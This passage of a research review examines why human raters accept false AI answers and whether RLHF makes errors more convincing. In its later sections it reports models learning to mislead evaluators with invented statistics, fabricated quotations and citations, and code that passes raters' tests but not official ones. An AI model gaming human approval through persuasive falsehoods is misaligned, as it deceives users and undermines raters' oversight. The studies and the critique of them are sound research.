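| Strong knowledge (K = 90%), fluency first | 14.5% | 33.5% | 19 points |
| Strong knowledge (K = 90%), knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% | 1 point |

The two models differ most for false statements that people are very likely to recognise as false. The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better, but Shechter and Klauer dispute the comparison in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). They point out that a false statement counted as "known" even if only 60% of earlier participants had answered correctly. The knowledge check was also easier than the judgement, because it showed the right answer beside a wrong one, such as "cheetah" beside "leopard". Someone who reads only the false sentence has to remember the cheetah without that reminder, and then notice that it conflicts with the sentence.

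Shechter and Klauer therefore revised the knowledge-first model so that retrieval could be harder for false statements. They applied both models to seven existing data sets, including those from 2015, and neither fitted clearly better. In a new experiment with 198 people, they added statements that were obviously false. Repetition raised acceptance by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for obviously false ones. The knowledge-first model fitted this pattern well, but the fluency-first model did not.

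Their second experiment, which gave 126 students in Freiburg a hint before each statement, had less clear results. For example, before reading that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, a student might learn that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Useful hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reliably change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, but it too failed the usual statistical test of fit. Both models predicted a larger repetition effect for false statements than for true ones, but the students showed the reverse.

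Knowledge probably protects people more than the title of the 2015 paper suggests, at least when it comes to mind readily, but repetition still had an effect even for obvious falsehoods. The two accounts also explain knowledge neglect differently. In the first, the feeling of ease stops readers from consulting their memory, and in the second, the false sentence fails to bring the right fact to mind. If the second is right, reminding raters of the relevant fact should help them more than advising them to distrust fluent text, and the hints in Freiburg helped a great deal.

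### Do people believe first and check later?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, drawing on Spinoza, proposed that understanding a claim includes accepting it at first, though others dispute this. In his account, rejecting the claim is a second step that takes effort, and a distracted reader may never get to it.

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested whether people initially believe what they read. Participants read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", and a moment later saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials they also had to press a button when a tone sounded, which interrupted their thinking. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the false definitions as false when they had not been interrupted, but only 35% when they had. Interruption made almost no difference to true definitions (55% without it and 58%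 with it). If people had held each definition in mind neutrally until they saw the label, interruption should have reduced accuracy about equally for both kinds.

These readers had no knowledge to check the definitions against. They also learned little from the label "false", since a monishna that is not a star could be almost anything. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found no such bias towards belief when it was informative to learn that a statement was false.

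Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, used claims about everyday matters instead. When people had relevant knowledge, they could reject false claims even while doing a second task. In another experiment, participants saw words one after another and had to say whether a particular word was spelt correctly. When the words formed a sentence they knew was false, such as "Soft soap is edible", they found it harder to answer "yes", even though the spelling was right. They had evidently registered that the sentence was false, although nobody had asked them to judge it. Murray Singer's reading-time experiments also support this account, because readers slowed down at sentences that contradicted an earlier part of the text.

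The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the theories. Readers believed claims by default when they knew nothing about them and depended on a label that they may not have had time to process, but they routinely checked sentences that quickly brought a clearly conflicting fact to mind. Neither side's key experiment used errors as subtle as the one in the Moses question, so readers may routinely check sentences against memory and still miss a wrong term that is close to the right one.

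Raters are in the same position as Gilbert's participants when they read a claim outside their knowledge and a note marks it as wrong. A busy rater who only half takes in the note could later remember the claim as true. Richter's results suggest that raters will easily reject blatant falsehoods on familiar subjects.

### When raters meet the same falsehood again

Nearly all AI output is fluent, so a rater who relies on ease of reading will accept more outputs, both true and false. If one model gives many users the same wrong answer, a rater checking a batch of its outputs may also see the same false claim several times, and the repetition can make it seem more true. Ye and colleagues found that reworded repeats had at least as large an effect as exact repeats, though only 16 of their 366 effect sizes came from reworded repeats.

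The rater's task when first reading a statement should matter a great deal. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations when people had first done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were. When people had judged truth from the start, it was only 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, likewise found that attention to accuracy at the first reading protects people later. Raters who check facts are closer to the people who judged truth from the start, while raters who score tone or helpfulness are closer to those who did an unrelated task, even if they check facts in the next batch.

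As a rough calculation, suppose a rater accepts 30% of false claims at first sight, and repetition shifts their judgement along a bell curve by the amounts above. They would then accept about 46% of repeated false claims after an unrelated first task, and about 34% after a first task of judging truth. Both figures may be too high, because most experiments use trivia chosen so that participants won't know the answer. With news headlines, which researchers did not always choose this way, the average effect was only 0.17. But the protection from judging truth early seems to disappear after about two days, and rating projects can run much longer.

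Repetition may also affect how much raters trust the model and what they think they already knew. Four experiments in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) indicate that people trust a source more when its statements are repeated. If this holds for AI systems, raters could come to trust a model more as it repeats the same mistake. According to The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*, people who have met a claim several times can also come to believe that they knew it all along. So raters' reports of what they knew before a project are unreliable once it has begun, and a knowledge check should come well before they see any outputs.

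Repeating a false statement does not always make it seem truer. When experimenters indicated in the first phase of a study that a statement was false, for instance by correcting people's answers, people later rated it, on average, as less true than a new statement. Labels that only marked a statement as false or disputed had no reliable effect, although few studies tested each method. A rater who learns that a claim was wrong may therefore be harder to fool when it comes up again, but in much rating work nobody tells raters which of their earlier judgements were wrong.

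No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether raters accept a falsehood more often after seeing it in several outputs from one model. Such a study would also need to repeat true claims, to determine whether raters had become worse at telling true claims from false ones or more willing to accept claims in general.

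## How often do people who rate AI outputs accept false ones?

In experiments published since 2024, people accepted about 50% to 80% of the false AI answers they saw. Most participants were students or people recruited online. They usually spent a minute or two on each answer and mostly had only their own knowledge to check it against. They also rejected some true answers, and in several experiments they could barely tell true answers from false ones.

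### Measured acceptance rates

Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In the first, they gave 359 people at a university laboratory seven short puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. These participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In the two later experiments, groups under similar conditions followed 74.6% and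 80.0% of the wrong answers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested people on errors that models made themselves, rather than planted errors like Shaw and Nave's. In the study, 200 Americans judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, about half of which were wrong. Each person read 40 answers with the model's explanations, estimated how likely each was to be right, and then chose their own answer. The pay suggests that they needed about a minute per question. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model had been right 39% of the time. These figures imply that they accepted about 78% of the wrong answers and rejected about 14% of the right ones.

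People can accept false answers more often than true ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people who saw an answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of incorrect answers and 67.2% of correct ones. They also felt more confident about the incorrect answers and spent less time on them, about 53 seconds compared with 63 for the correct ones.

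The lowest rate comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had correctly answered eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of its answers were right and four were wrong. The task took about 20 minutes, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Those who saw only the model's answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones.

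In these four studies, people judged an answer or chose one of their own. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the model also argued back. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of these with GPT-4.5. The experimenters told the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make things up, but told the students only that "the advisor" might be wrong and that they should think critically. The last question they discussed was one they had been unsure of, and the model always argued against their original answer. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged 1.2. Of the students whose original answer had been right, 82% switched to the wrong one. Of those who had been wrong, 76% switched to the right one.

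| Study | False answers accepted | True answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 79.8% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, multiple choice | about 78% | about 14% | 0.29 |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, bare answers | 78.2% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Palod and colleagues, bare answers | 54.2% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| Jones and colleagues, last question | 82% | 24% | −0.21 |

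The sensitivities in the table are rough, because they treat all the participants in a study as a single rater. But they show that Palod and colleagues' participants, who accepted the fewest wrong answers, were not the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted fewer wrong answers mainly because they rejected more answers overall, both right and wrong. One likely reason is that they only had to say "incorrect", while Shaw and Nave's participants had to come up with another answer if they rejected the chatbot's. Raters who must correct false outputs may therefore accept more of them than raters who only have to flag them, even if both are equally good at spotting errors.

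With sensitivity this low, being more suspicious would not have helped participants much. If half the answers are false and d′ is 0.29, even someone using the best possible criterion would judge only about 56% of answers correctly. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments judged about 53% correctly.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly from people's estimates by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People reading the models' ordinary explanations reached 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities reached 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

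### How far these rates apply elsewhere

Several of these experiments used questions that people tend to get wrong anyway. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and the paper attributes the higher agreement with incorrect answers to this choice. Jones and colleagues picked questions on which students did no better than chance. Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot always gave the wrong answer that people find most tempting. Someone who already believes a falsehood will accept it from any source, so some of this acceptance has little to do with AI.

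A reader of the "basilar ganglia" report was in a different position, since nobody is naturally inclined to call that part of the brain by an artery's name. The errors in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues are closer to this case because the models made them unprompted. But they were in answers to exam questions that most participants could not have answered themselves. None of the five studies measured how often people accept an AI's unprompted error about something they know well.

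In most of these experiments, about half of the answers were false. That share is higher than in some samples from everyday use, though not always by much. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 251 of 800 answers from real conversations, or 31%. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 report that found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI responses. Newer models may make fewer errors.

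Suppose raters screened a batch in which 31% of answers were false. Of the answers they accepted, 28% would be false at the error rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 29% at those from Steyvers and colleagues, and 34% at those from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which is worse than the original batch. These experiments used harder questions than many raters face, but if the same error rates held, discarding everything the raters rejected would barely lower the share of false answers, if it lowered it at all.

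People who can look things up should accept fewer false outputs, since *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that search results helped people detect hallucinations. The rates in the table therefore apply best to raters who judge from reading alone.

Surveys give different results, but they count only the errors that people noticed. In Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of the chatbot users surveyed in German-speaking countries said they had come across hallucinations, and 18% said they had not. More than half of those who had come across them said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. People who rely on that sign would miss a well-written error, so the survey would not count it.

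Rating scales have a similar limitation. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) asked 193 people to rate how reliable chatbots' answers seemed, on a scale from −1 to +1. Factual accuracy scored 0.34 on average, and presenting information without deception scored only 0.09. Müller and colleagues say they did not establish whether the answers were true, so their data cannot show whether the answers people doubted were the false ones.

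### Tone, length and detail

In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues tested whether presentation affects acceptance by varying how each answer was explained without changing whether it was true. Each of the nine versions began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For the multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 answered, the long versions had about 115 words and the short ones about 34.

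People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the model sounded more certain. They trusted answers with long explanations most, then those with short explanations, then those with only a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw only the statement of confidence. In signal detection terms, longer explanations loosened people's criterion and left their sensitivity about the same.

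The effect of tone is hard to isolate because the model often invented reasons for doubt when it had to sound unsure. For example, it correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. The unsure version included the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. People who trusted such an answer less may have been reacting to the argument as well as to the tone.

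Sensitivity to tone would be useful if a model's wording were confident only when its answer was likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a model by keeping only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not choose more correct answers themselves, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

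Palod and colleagues varied the supporting text instead of the length. Some participants saw the full reasoning that the model produced before answering. Others saw either a summary of that reasoning, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or an explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ |
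|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Explanation for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 |
| Explanation for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the full reasoning and the one-sided explanation persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation makes them better judges. People who saw the full reasoning accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw nothing, and many more right ones. Their sensitivity and overall accuracy (60.4%) were as high as those of people who saw the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 percentage points, compared with about 14 for right answers.

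The groups are also too small to compare reliably. Each had about 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 7-point advantage of the two-sided explanation over no explanation could easily be chance.

The evidence better supports the idea that feeling helped makes people accept an answer. When participants said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But their judgement of the answer may instead have affected how they rated the reasoning, since someone who has decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

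These results partly agree with a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite. It found that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. The results for one-sided explanations fit that finding, but those for full reasoning mostly do not. Full reasoning about an exam problem may contain steps that a high-school graduate can check, while a general defence of the answer may not.

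References and familiar wording can also make a text more believable without making it more accurate. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted text more when it contained references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, and trusted it less once they had checked them. Oliveira and colleagues found that plausible-looking citations helped to conceal distorted content. According to Müller and colleagues, people also judge an answer more faithful to its sources when its wording overlaps with the wording of those sources. A rater who doesn't open the references can't tell whether the support they appear to give is real or invented.

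In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues found that talking with the model persuaded people substantially more than a line stating which answer the assistant thought correct. In a comparison with human advisers, people followed the model 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but the experimenters did not vary it separately, so it may have been more common in conversations that were already going well.

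### Did the raters know better?

An acceptance rate does not show whether the rater lacked the relevant knowledge, failed to use it, gave in to an argument or let the error pass. Most of these studies didn't test what raters knew, so they can't separate missing knowledge from knowledge neglect for any individual, though some contain clues.

Lack of knowledge probably explains most of the acceptance of false answers in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, less often than the model had been on the same questions. People without specialist training score about 35% on similar four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. A reader who knows so little about a subject will rarely remember anything that contradicts a false answer, however carefully they read.

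Shaw and Nave's participants often had the ability to solve the puzzles themselves. A comparison group without the chatbot got 45.8% of the same puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Similarly, a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, cited by Müller and colleagues, found that help from a language model improved people's fact-checking unless the model was convincingly wrong, in which case their judgements got worse.

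As a rough estimate based on the comparison group, a third of the people who followed a faulty answer would have solved the puzzle alone, and the other two thirds would probably have got it wrong anyway. Faulty answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles with faulty answers, and it could mislead them only on those, so accuracy there fell by about 27 points. People followed the faulty answer in 80% of these cases, and 27 is about a third of 80.

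That third resembles knowledge neglect, in that people could have found the right answer and did not. But people already remember that Noah built the Ark, whereas they have to work out the answer to a puzzle, and someone who asks a chatbot may never have started. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it, because they believe people who surrender stop deliberating altogether.

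Acceptance rates don't show whether people stopped thinking. Some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, since it defended the answer that had probably occurred to them first. Shaw and Nave also accept that it can be sensible to rely on a system that is usually right, and participants couldn't have known that the experimenters had tampered with this one. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer.

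People who followed a faulty answer did not seem to sense that something was wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the ratings did not differ significantly between puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and puzzles where it was set to be wrong. By contrast, Beucler and colleagues found at least some doubt among people who fell for the Moses illusion. An explanation may remove that doubt, or people may have been rating the chatbot's ability instead of their own.

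Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence of persuasion because they recorded people's answers before the conversation. On the last question, though, the students had been only 21% confident on average, so many of those who started out right had probably guessed. The researchers' formula estimated that about 40% would switch by chance at that level of confidence. The study had no control group that answered twice without the conversation, so that figure is an assumption about how people behave.

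The first conversation is a stronger test because it concerned a question that the student had answered with high confidence (91% on average for questions of this type), and the student had not yet seen the model make a mistake. When the model argued against a right answer, 61% of students abandoned it after a short conversation. The same formula would predict less than 5% by chance. However, the study's design implies that only about 30 students were in this position. Their confidence was also a poor guide to what they knew, since students got only 49% of all the two-choice questions right.

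Real raters may not learn from such experiences. When Jones and colleagues told students the correct answer after each conversation, the students became less willing to follow a model that was always wrong. Without this feedback, students followed the model that was always wrong 48% of the time, and one that had always been right 38% of the time.

Palod and colleagues came closest to checking what participants knew. Before each answer appeared, participants said whether they knew the solution, might work it out with time, or could not solve the problem. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time if they had said they knew the solution and 47% of the time if they had said they could not solve the problem. Knowledge therefore seems to help a great deal when people see only the answer.

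Even among participants who claimed to know the solution, between 21% and 33% of the answers they accepted were false, depending on what they saw with the answer. Some had surely overestimated themselves. Everyone in this group had to write down their solution before seeing the AI's, so their answers could show who really knew it, but the published breakdown sorts people by what they claimed to know. The group's accuracy was only 64% with the full reasoning and 62% with the two-sided explanation. Extra text might distract people who already know the answer, but the sample is probably too small to tell. The exact figure for the two-sided explanation, 61.5%, is what 8 correct judgements out of 13 would give.

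None of these studies directly tested whether raters notice errors and let them pass. Palod and colleagues paid participants for each correct judgement, which gave them a reason to reject any errors they noticed. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes while they judged AI text. Activity differed between the hallucinated words they caught and those they misjudged, in ways the study links to attention and reasoning. The recordings could also be used to predict whether a passage contained a hallucination, but the predictions were worse for errors the reader had missed.

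If readers had usually noticed these errors and kept quiet, their brain activity should have looked more like that of people who caught them. The finding is therefore some evidence against the idea that raters notice errors but let them pass. It doesn't distinguish knowledge neglect from missing knowledge, because the brain might respond weakly to an error either when the reader overlooks a contradiction or when the reader knows nothing that the error contradicts.

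## Does training on human approval make false outputs more convincing?

Developers often use raters' judgements of a model's outputs to train that model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a false output that raters believe is true gets the same approval as a true one.

### Two ways to gain approval

Suppose raters approve 90% of a model's true answers and 50% of its false ones, and the model is right half the time. Overall approval is then 70%. If training makes the false answers convincing enough that raters approve 70% of them, overall approval rises to 80%, even though the model is still right only half the time. The model would have to be right 75% of the time to reach 80% approval through accuracy alone.

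If a is the share of answers that are true, T the share of true answers that raters approve and F the share of false answers that they approve, then

approval = aT + (1 − a)F

Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds T − F points of approval, which is 0.4 in the example. Raising the false acceptance rate, F, by one point adds 1 − a points, or 0.5. If F rises to 70%, another point of accuracy adds only 0.2, so the model gains less approval from being right as its errors become more convincing. If the model is right 90% of the time, raising F by one point adds only 0.1. The pressure towards convincing errors should therefore be strongest on tasks that the model often gets wrong and raters cannot easily check.

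The arithmetic doesn't show which of the two routes training will take. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that this depends partly on the answers the model already gives. The paper analyses a standard version of RLHF, which raises the score of a model's answers while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes for high scores, then rescales the results to add up to one. A type of answer becomes more common if its average value of e^(βr) is higher than that of the other answers. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but this result holds for any type of answer.

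An invented example shows why the strength of training matters. In it, half of a model's answers are true. Most of the false answers are clumsy, but a few are argued so well that they score higher than the true ones.

| Type of answer | Score r | Before training | Mild training (β = 1) | Strong training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 50% | 62% | 33% |
| False and clumsy | 0 | 45% | 21% | 1% |
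| False and convincing | 2 | 5% | 17% | 66% |

True answers score 1 on average and false ones 0.2, and mild training makes the model more accurate. Strong training makes it less accurate because it favours the highest-scoring answers, which are the convincing falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues note that such reversals are possible. They also point out that optimisation amplifies a bias in the scores but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the judgements or from how the reward model learnt from them.

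A model might also find answers that the reward model scores highly but that any person would reject at once. People are at risk of accepting false answers only if whatever raises the score also persuades them.

### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human raters on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025). The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. In the second, the model wrote programs to solve problems from a set called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

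The researchers used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained each model to imitate good examples, then compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they ran reinforcement learning twice, with different reward models. The "task-specific" reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the "general" one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two chatbots' answers.

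For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' later judgements, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' judgements.

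The 35 people who rated the reading answers were hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had already dropped candidates who did poorly in a practice round, including some who agreed blindly with the model. Raters earned more money for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

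| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False outputs accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False outputs accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise, in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| All judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were wrong, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
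| Rise in overall approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report that false acceptance rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were 59% and 62%. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers.

After training with the task-specific reward, raters judged 58.5% of the reading answers wrongly, which is worse than chance. If about half of the answers were true both before and after training, raters' sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 0.4 to −0.4 with the task-specific reward and from about 0.5 to 0.1 with the general one. These estimates are rough because Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Still, they suggest that training made true and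 false answers harder to tell apart, as well as making raters more lenient.

Most raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs, with the share ranging from 71% to 90% depending on the setting. The programming result, based on only ten raters, barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Raters did not put less effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

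Wen and colleagues also read the outputs and the raters' comments to find out what had changed. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often weakened by irrelevant quotations or by switching from one option to the other. After RLHF, its arguments consistently supported the option it chose, and its invented statistics and quotations fitted them better. One rater who saw fabricated figures wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

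After training, the wrong programs were less readable and contained fewer of the slips that raters usually looked for first. They also often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one case, the worse program looked better on the rater's tests. The trained model's program passed all of them but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

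As a check, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, the arguments for wrong answers stayed unconvincing because the reward did not depend on the arguments. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

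Missing knowledge and persuasion explain these results better than knowledge neglect, the kind of error seen in the Moses illusion. At 250 words a minute, a rater could read about 750 words in three minutes, perhaps a fifth of a passage. Raters who accepted a wrong answer had often never seen the sentence that contradicted it.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that mistakes in the training set-up may have produced much of the effect. They first posted the critique in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers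 pay people to judge outputs.

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment. When they re-ran the code for the reading task, their trained models settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The released pre-RLHF model already answered B 88.5% of the time. Looking for the cause, they found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the model read it. They had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it classified about 86% to 88% of the cut passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

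The reward model scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, without the passage. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so better arguments were almost the only way to a higher score.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

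They then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, by giving the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The corrected run also differed in other ways. Chandna and colleagues switched to the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 cannot process such long inputs. They had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and they rewrote the prompts to describe a system that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the passage exactly. If those marks affected the reward model's scores, inventing quotations would have become a poor way to score well.

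To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and this no longer happened even with the text missing. The new base model or the new prompts must therefore have played a part, which conflicts with their statement that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in the original experiment.

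A steady accuracy rate also doesn't rule out the effect Wen and colleagues found in people, because their raters accepted more false answers even though accuracy hardly changed. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers from the corrected run more convincing than the earlier ones.

Even if false answers did become more convincing, raters might accept fewer of them overall. Suppose the share of false answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, while the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of 100 answers, the number of false ones would fall from 51 to 28, so raters would accept about 20 false answers after training, compared with about 24 before.

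### The reply and what survives

In a written reply, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build to study a particular failure. They wanted to imitate the flawed supervision that results when raters lack the time to check every argument against a long text. They did not instruct the models to deceive anyone or directly reward deception. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, though they accept that leading developers may have enough computing power to avoid this. They also accept that people may disagree about where unintended deception begins.

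Their defence of the reward model is partly convincing, because raters who judge claims outside their knowledge also have to go by how good an argument sounds. But Wen and colleagues based the set-up partly on earlier research in which judges could not read the whole text either, and Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The original paper also didn't explain why the reward model wasn't given the passage. An appendix table leaves the passage out of the reward models' inputs, but it leaves it out of the trained model's inputs too, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand.

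Cutting the passages is harder to defend. Imperfect supervision is a normal part of RLHF, but a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would try to make sure the model could read it. With the text cut, the model could rarely gain more approval by being right, which was one of the two ways to gain it in the worked example.

The critique does not undermine the human measurements. Raters accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained models, and techniques that the models had learnt from an automatic reward worked on people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make errors more convincing when the reward cannot detect them and accuracy is hard to improve. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does the same, and the 24-point increase is a poor guide to how large the effect would be. The critique applies less to the programming result, but the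 reward there came from two automatic tests, not from a model of human approval.

### Evidence from other models

Later studies have found changes in model outputs that fit the approval argument, but they did not measure whether people accept more falsehoods. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave a perfect satisfaction score to more responses after RLHF, bringing the share above 80%. In the Marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with statements that are literally true). Text can contain more of all four without fooling a careful rater.

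Citations can make an answer more believable even when they are invented. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the original ones.

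Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which citations were real. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater who counts references without opening them might make the same choice, but the study had no human raters.

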